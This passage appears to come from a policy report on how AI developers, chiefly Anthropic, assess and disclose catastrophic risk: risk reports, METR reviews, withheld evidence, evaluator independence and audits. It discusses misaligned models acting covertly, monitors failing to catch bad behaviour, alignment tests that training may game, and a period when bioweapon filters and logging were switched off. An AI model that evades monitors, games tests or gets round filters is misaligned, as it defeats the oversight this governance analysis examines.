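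Liability is the hardest of the three. Hoefer notes that a candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. GovAI proposes trying safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. But too generous a safe harbour would let a company escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it. Aviation's approach looks better. It has one channel for confidential reports of near misses and another for compulsory investigations once someone outside the company has been harmed.

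A company that searches harder for incidents will have more to report. Anthropic looks worse than a rival that never checked its own transcripts, and a regulator who judged companies by their number of incidents would reward the rival. Reports should therefore state how many runs the company searched and what share of deliberately planted failures its monitors caught. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a company that reports no incidents is safe or didn't look for them.

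## Who makes the judgement at AI companies and who can check it

Outsiders who want to know whether a new model is safe depend heavily on its developer. The company's staff choose the tests, interpret the results and advise on whether to release the model, and the company's executives make the decision.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic sets out its rules for catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that it first published in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the framework as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, although a footnote let Anthropic relax the safeguards if a rival went ahead without similar ones.

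In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the implied promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, gives the company's two main reasons. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly measures.

Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports, in which the company assesses the catastrophic risk from its models and explains why it is proceeding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found, calls for a report every three to six months. Each report covers every public model, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significantly more risk than those it has already reported on. Anthropic can release a new model between reports, but if the model is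 significantly more capable, it must publish a separate risk analysis for it.

Anthropic's specialists write the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to release. They normally approve the assessment before telling the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

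Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if two conditions hold. The first is that the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or that AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The second is that Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge the conclusion. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions hold. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review, but it had not requested one for the August report. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

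Anthropic can also change the criteria for judging its models, and it revised the policy four times between February and July. In May it changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report says Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

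Anthropic says the new wording describes the danger better, and it may well. But a limit is a weak check if the company can change it as its models get close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, expects AI companies to change a limit whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants limits to be much harder to change, especially when a release is pending.

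### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk, the danger it adds, can be small even when the absolute risk is large. Suppose the models now on sale give terrorists a 1% chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack, and a new model would raise the absolute risk to 1.1%. The new model's marginal risk is only 0.1 percentage points, and its developer may think the benefits justify that. If ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points for the same reason, the absolute risk reaches 2%.

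Anthropic's policy allows the company to go ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, but attaches conditions. The company must state the absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on rivals' actions to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with them, explain the benefits and say what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board, the trust and the two executives must all approve the report.

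The comparison requires facts about rivals' models and safeguards, which companies mostly keep from each other. Readers therefore have to trust the company's judgement of its competitors as well as of itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework differ from Anthropic's policy in the details. The table uses the versions the two companies published in 2025.

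| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
| Outside review | Compulsory in narrow conditions, or if the trust asks | When the company thinks it is warranted and feasible | When the company thinks it is useful |
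| What rivals' behaviour can change | Whether a risk is worth taking | How strong the safeguards must be, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Whether the company adopts the recommended safeguards |

OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. At all three companies, people inside the company make the final decision and can take competitors into account.

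### Tracing one conclusion

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR examined the argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The table breaks the argument into steps.

| Step | Support | Kind of evidence |
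|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | The model did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to settle this, so Anthropic surveyed 16 staff | Staff judgement |
| Five staff who at first gave less reassuring answers did not really disagree | Anthropic sent them follow-up messages | Staff judgement |
| A model that can't fully automate AI research can't speed it up dangerously | The report did not address this possibility | Unstated assumption |
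| AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields | It is the field that Anthropic's staff understand best | Staff judgement |
| Opus 4.6 has not automated any dangerous field | METR's own tests, and months of public use with no credible report of it | Tests and operating record, both added by METR |

The survey could not have supported the conclusion even if every answer was right. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 in 1,000.

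One of the five participants never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, but the report also said that none of them believed it did. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct this.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR came from months of public use, so Anthropic could not have had it when it released the model.

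Incidents played a larger part in the August report, which raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks this assessment into eight main claims. Tests support some of them, such as the claim that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Others rely on experience with earlier models, and several depend on the company catching bad behaviour in time.

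The break-ins that Anthropic announced in July count against that last group. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, also complains in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught them.

Anthropic did not calculate the new rating from the incidents. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but that it chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. Senior people had disagreed about which rating to choose. The change was probably a sensible response to a bad surprise, but Anthropic does not attach a probability to either rating, so nobody can later check whether its judgement was well calibrated.

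We know about the internal disagreement because Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages and documents and asked it whether the draft report left anything out. The model's response described the section as largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. Anthropic published this criticism and accepted it as fair. The review was a useful search for omissions but not an independent one, as the response also noted.

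### Cotra's argument for showing the evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that what companies say about the risk of people losing control of AI is usually too general for anyone to confirm or refute. Much of the debate about outside checks assumes that companies' claims are definite enough to check. But there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them.

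She argues that lasting safety will need industry-wide technical standards. To write them, people first have to agree on how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well that works. They can't agree if they only have a company's or an evaluator's verdict. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can.

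Publication would let rival companies copy a safeguard and find out whether it works on their own models. They rarely learn this in private because sharing details with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

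Cotra works at METR, which does this kind of investigation, although she says the views are her own. She admits that full openness isn't possible. Her team's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the instructions the team gave to the AI agents that read the transcripts.

One objection is that aviation developed strict standards while manufacturers kept a great deal secret, because regulators could see the confidential documents. That can work for a single approval if the regulator is competent and has the power to demand evidence. But the FAA's staff and Boeing's delegated reviewers both saw the 787 battery documents and missed the crucial assumption. An AI regulator would also have much less agreed engineering to rely on. Cotra's argument is strongest for a field like AI, where people haven't yet worked out what good evidence looks like.

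### What companies withhold, and why

Anthropic's policy lists four main grounds for removing material from a risk report: legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. Some of these are easy to accept, such as public safety, since a full account of how someone got past a biological-weapons filter would help others do the same.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a real safety concern if faster progress is dangerous, but a company would also give this reason to protect its lead, and the public can't tell how much each motive counted.

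The missing details can matter. The public version of the August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative, particularly because Anthropic's threshold for automated research also involves a doubling.

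METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk in July was low. But METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report had little chance of reaching that view themselves.

### How independent the checks are

A developer that delays a release loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival. The people who judge the risk work for that developer and know it would prefer to release. This gives them a reason to stop looking for problems once their findings support a release, even if they are honest.

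David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was in a good position to know how the reports were written, so his criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's, but his remark about culture doesn't show that any particular risk estimate was wrong.

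AI companies don't always put commercial interest first. Anthropic decided not to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On 30 November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever really pause. It has now paused releases, though not development, and the decision still rests with the company rather than an outsider.

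Outside evaluators also work on terms that the companies set. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, for example, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased its confidence that the results weren't misleading. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the risk from agents inside their companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. A separate, lighter review came in October from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Here is how METR's access to Anthropic changed over the year:

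| Review of Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, published in May | Extra private documents and answers to questions | Veto or redact it; it redacted nothing |
| Misalignment, published in October | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact it; it redacted nothing |
| Speed of AI research, published in November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact it; it removed most of the key evidence |

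METR saw much more in November, but a smaller share of the important information was public. One improvement is that METR could say when a conclusion depended on missing evidence.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun, and proposes making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Embedding evaluators would be a large improvement on having them review a finished report, because they could find evidence that the company hadn't thought to include.

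Job prospects, as well as money, can make an evaluator less independent. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for work. But the field is small and people change jobs often. The Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, by Ziosi and colleagues, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they show that a reviewer may be assessing a future employer.

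### What governments require and propose

The EU has the strongest legal requirements. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice finished in 2025 sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code agrees to send regulators a report on each new model's risks. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and the European Commission can fine a developer or order a model off the market. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

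In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors will start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

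The UK AI Security Institute has good testers, but no law backs them, and it examines models because companies let it. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that this arrangement does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee of MPs found ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of independent verification, safety evidence before release, and a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It also wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.

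The first gap the committee identifies is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, and it says that government, answerable to Parliament, should ultimately decide what risks society accepts. It is better for government to decide this than company executives, because the public would bear most of the harm. But the committee can only make recommendations, and it acknowledges that American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's reach develop most of the leading models. A British order could block British customers' access to a hosted model but couldn't recall published weights.

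### What an auditor can verify

A financial auditor can check a company's profit because accounting rules define profit. There is no agreed method for measuring the risk of an AI catastrophe, so an auditor can't check an estimate of that risk in the same way, but can still check many other things.

The most valuable checks may be routine ones. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms that contractors used to rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, and the February risk report didn't cover these platforms. An auditor could have found the gap by sending a forbidden request through every route into the models and checking whether the filters blocked it.

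Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff read 92 of those it flagged. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thinks the lapse very probably did no harm. However, it now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that other lapses exist that it doesn't know about.

Auditors can also do the following without an agreed measure of risk:

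- rerun tests and recount results, which would catch a missing survey answer recorded as a no
- check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, as METR did with the 50% option
- compare the public report with the private one
- find out which staff disagreed, and whether the executives saw their objections before deciding.

Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review is useful, but a company can follow every procedure and still reach the wrong answer. Nothing in Anthropic's policy would have stopped it from basing a conclusion on a badly designed survey.

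An auditor's conclusion that the risk is low is also an expert judgement, with all the weaknesses of the company's own except, perhaps, a stake in the answer. The auditor would be more useful if it gave a probability, listed the evidence it couldn't see and said what finding would change its mind. Other people could then challenge the estimate and, for harms common enough to count, eventually compare it with how often the harm occurred.
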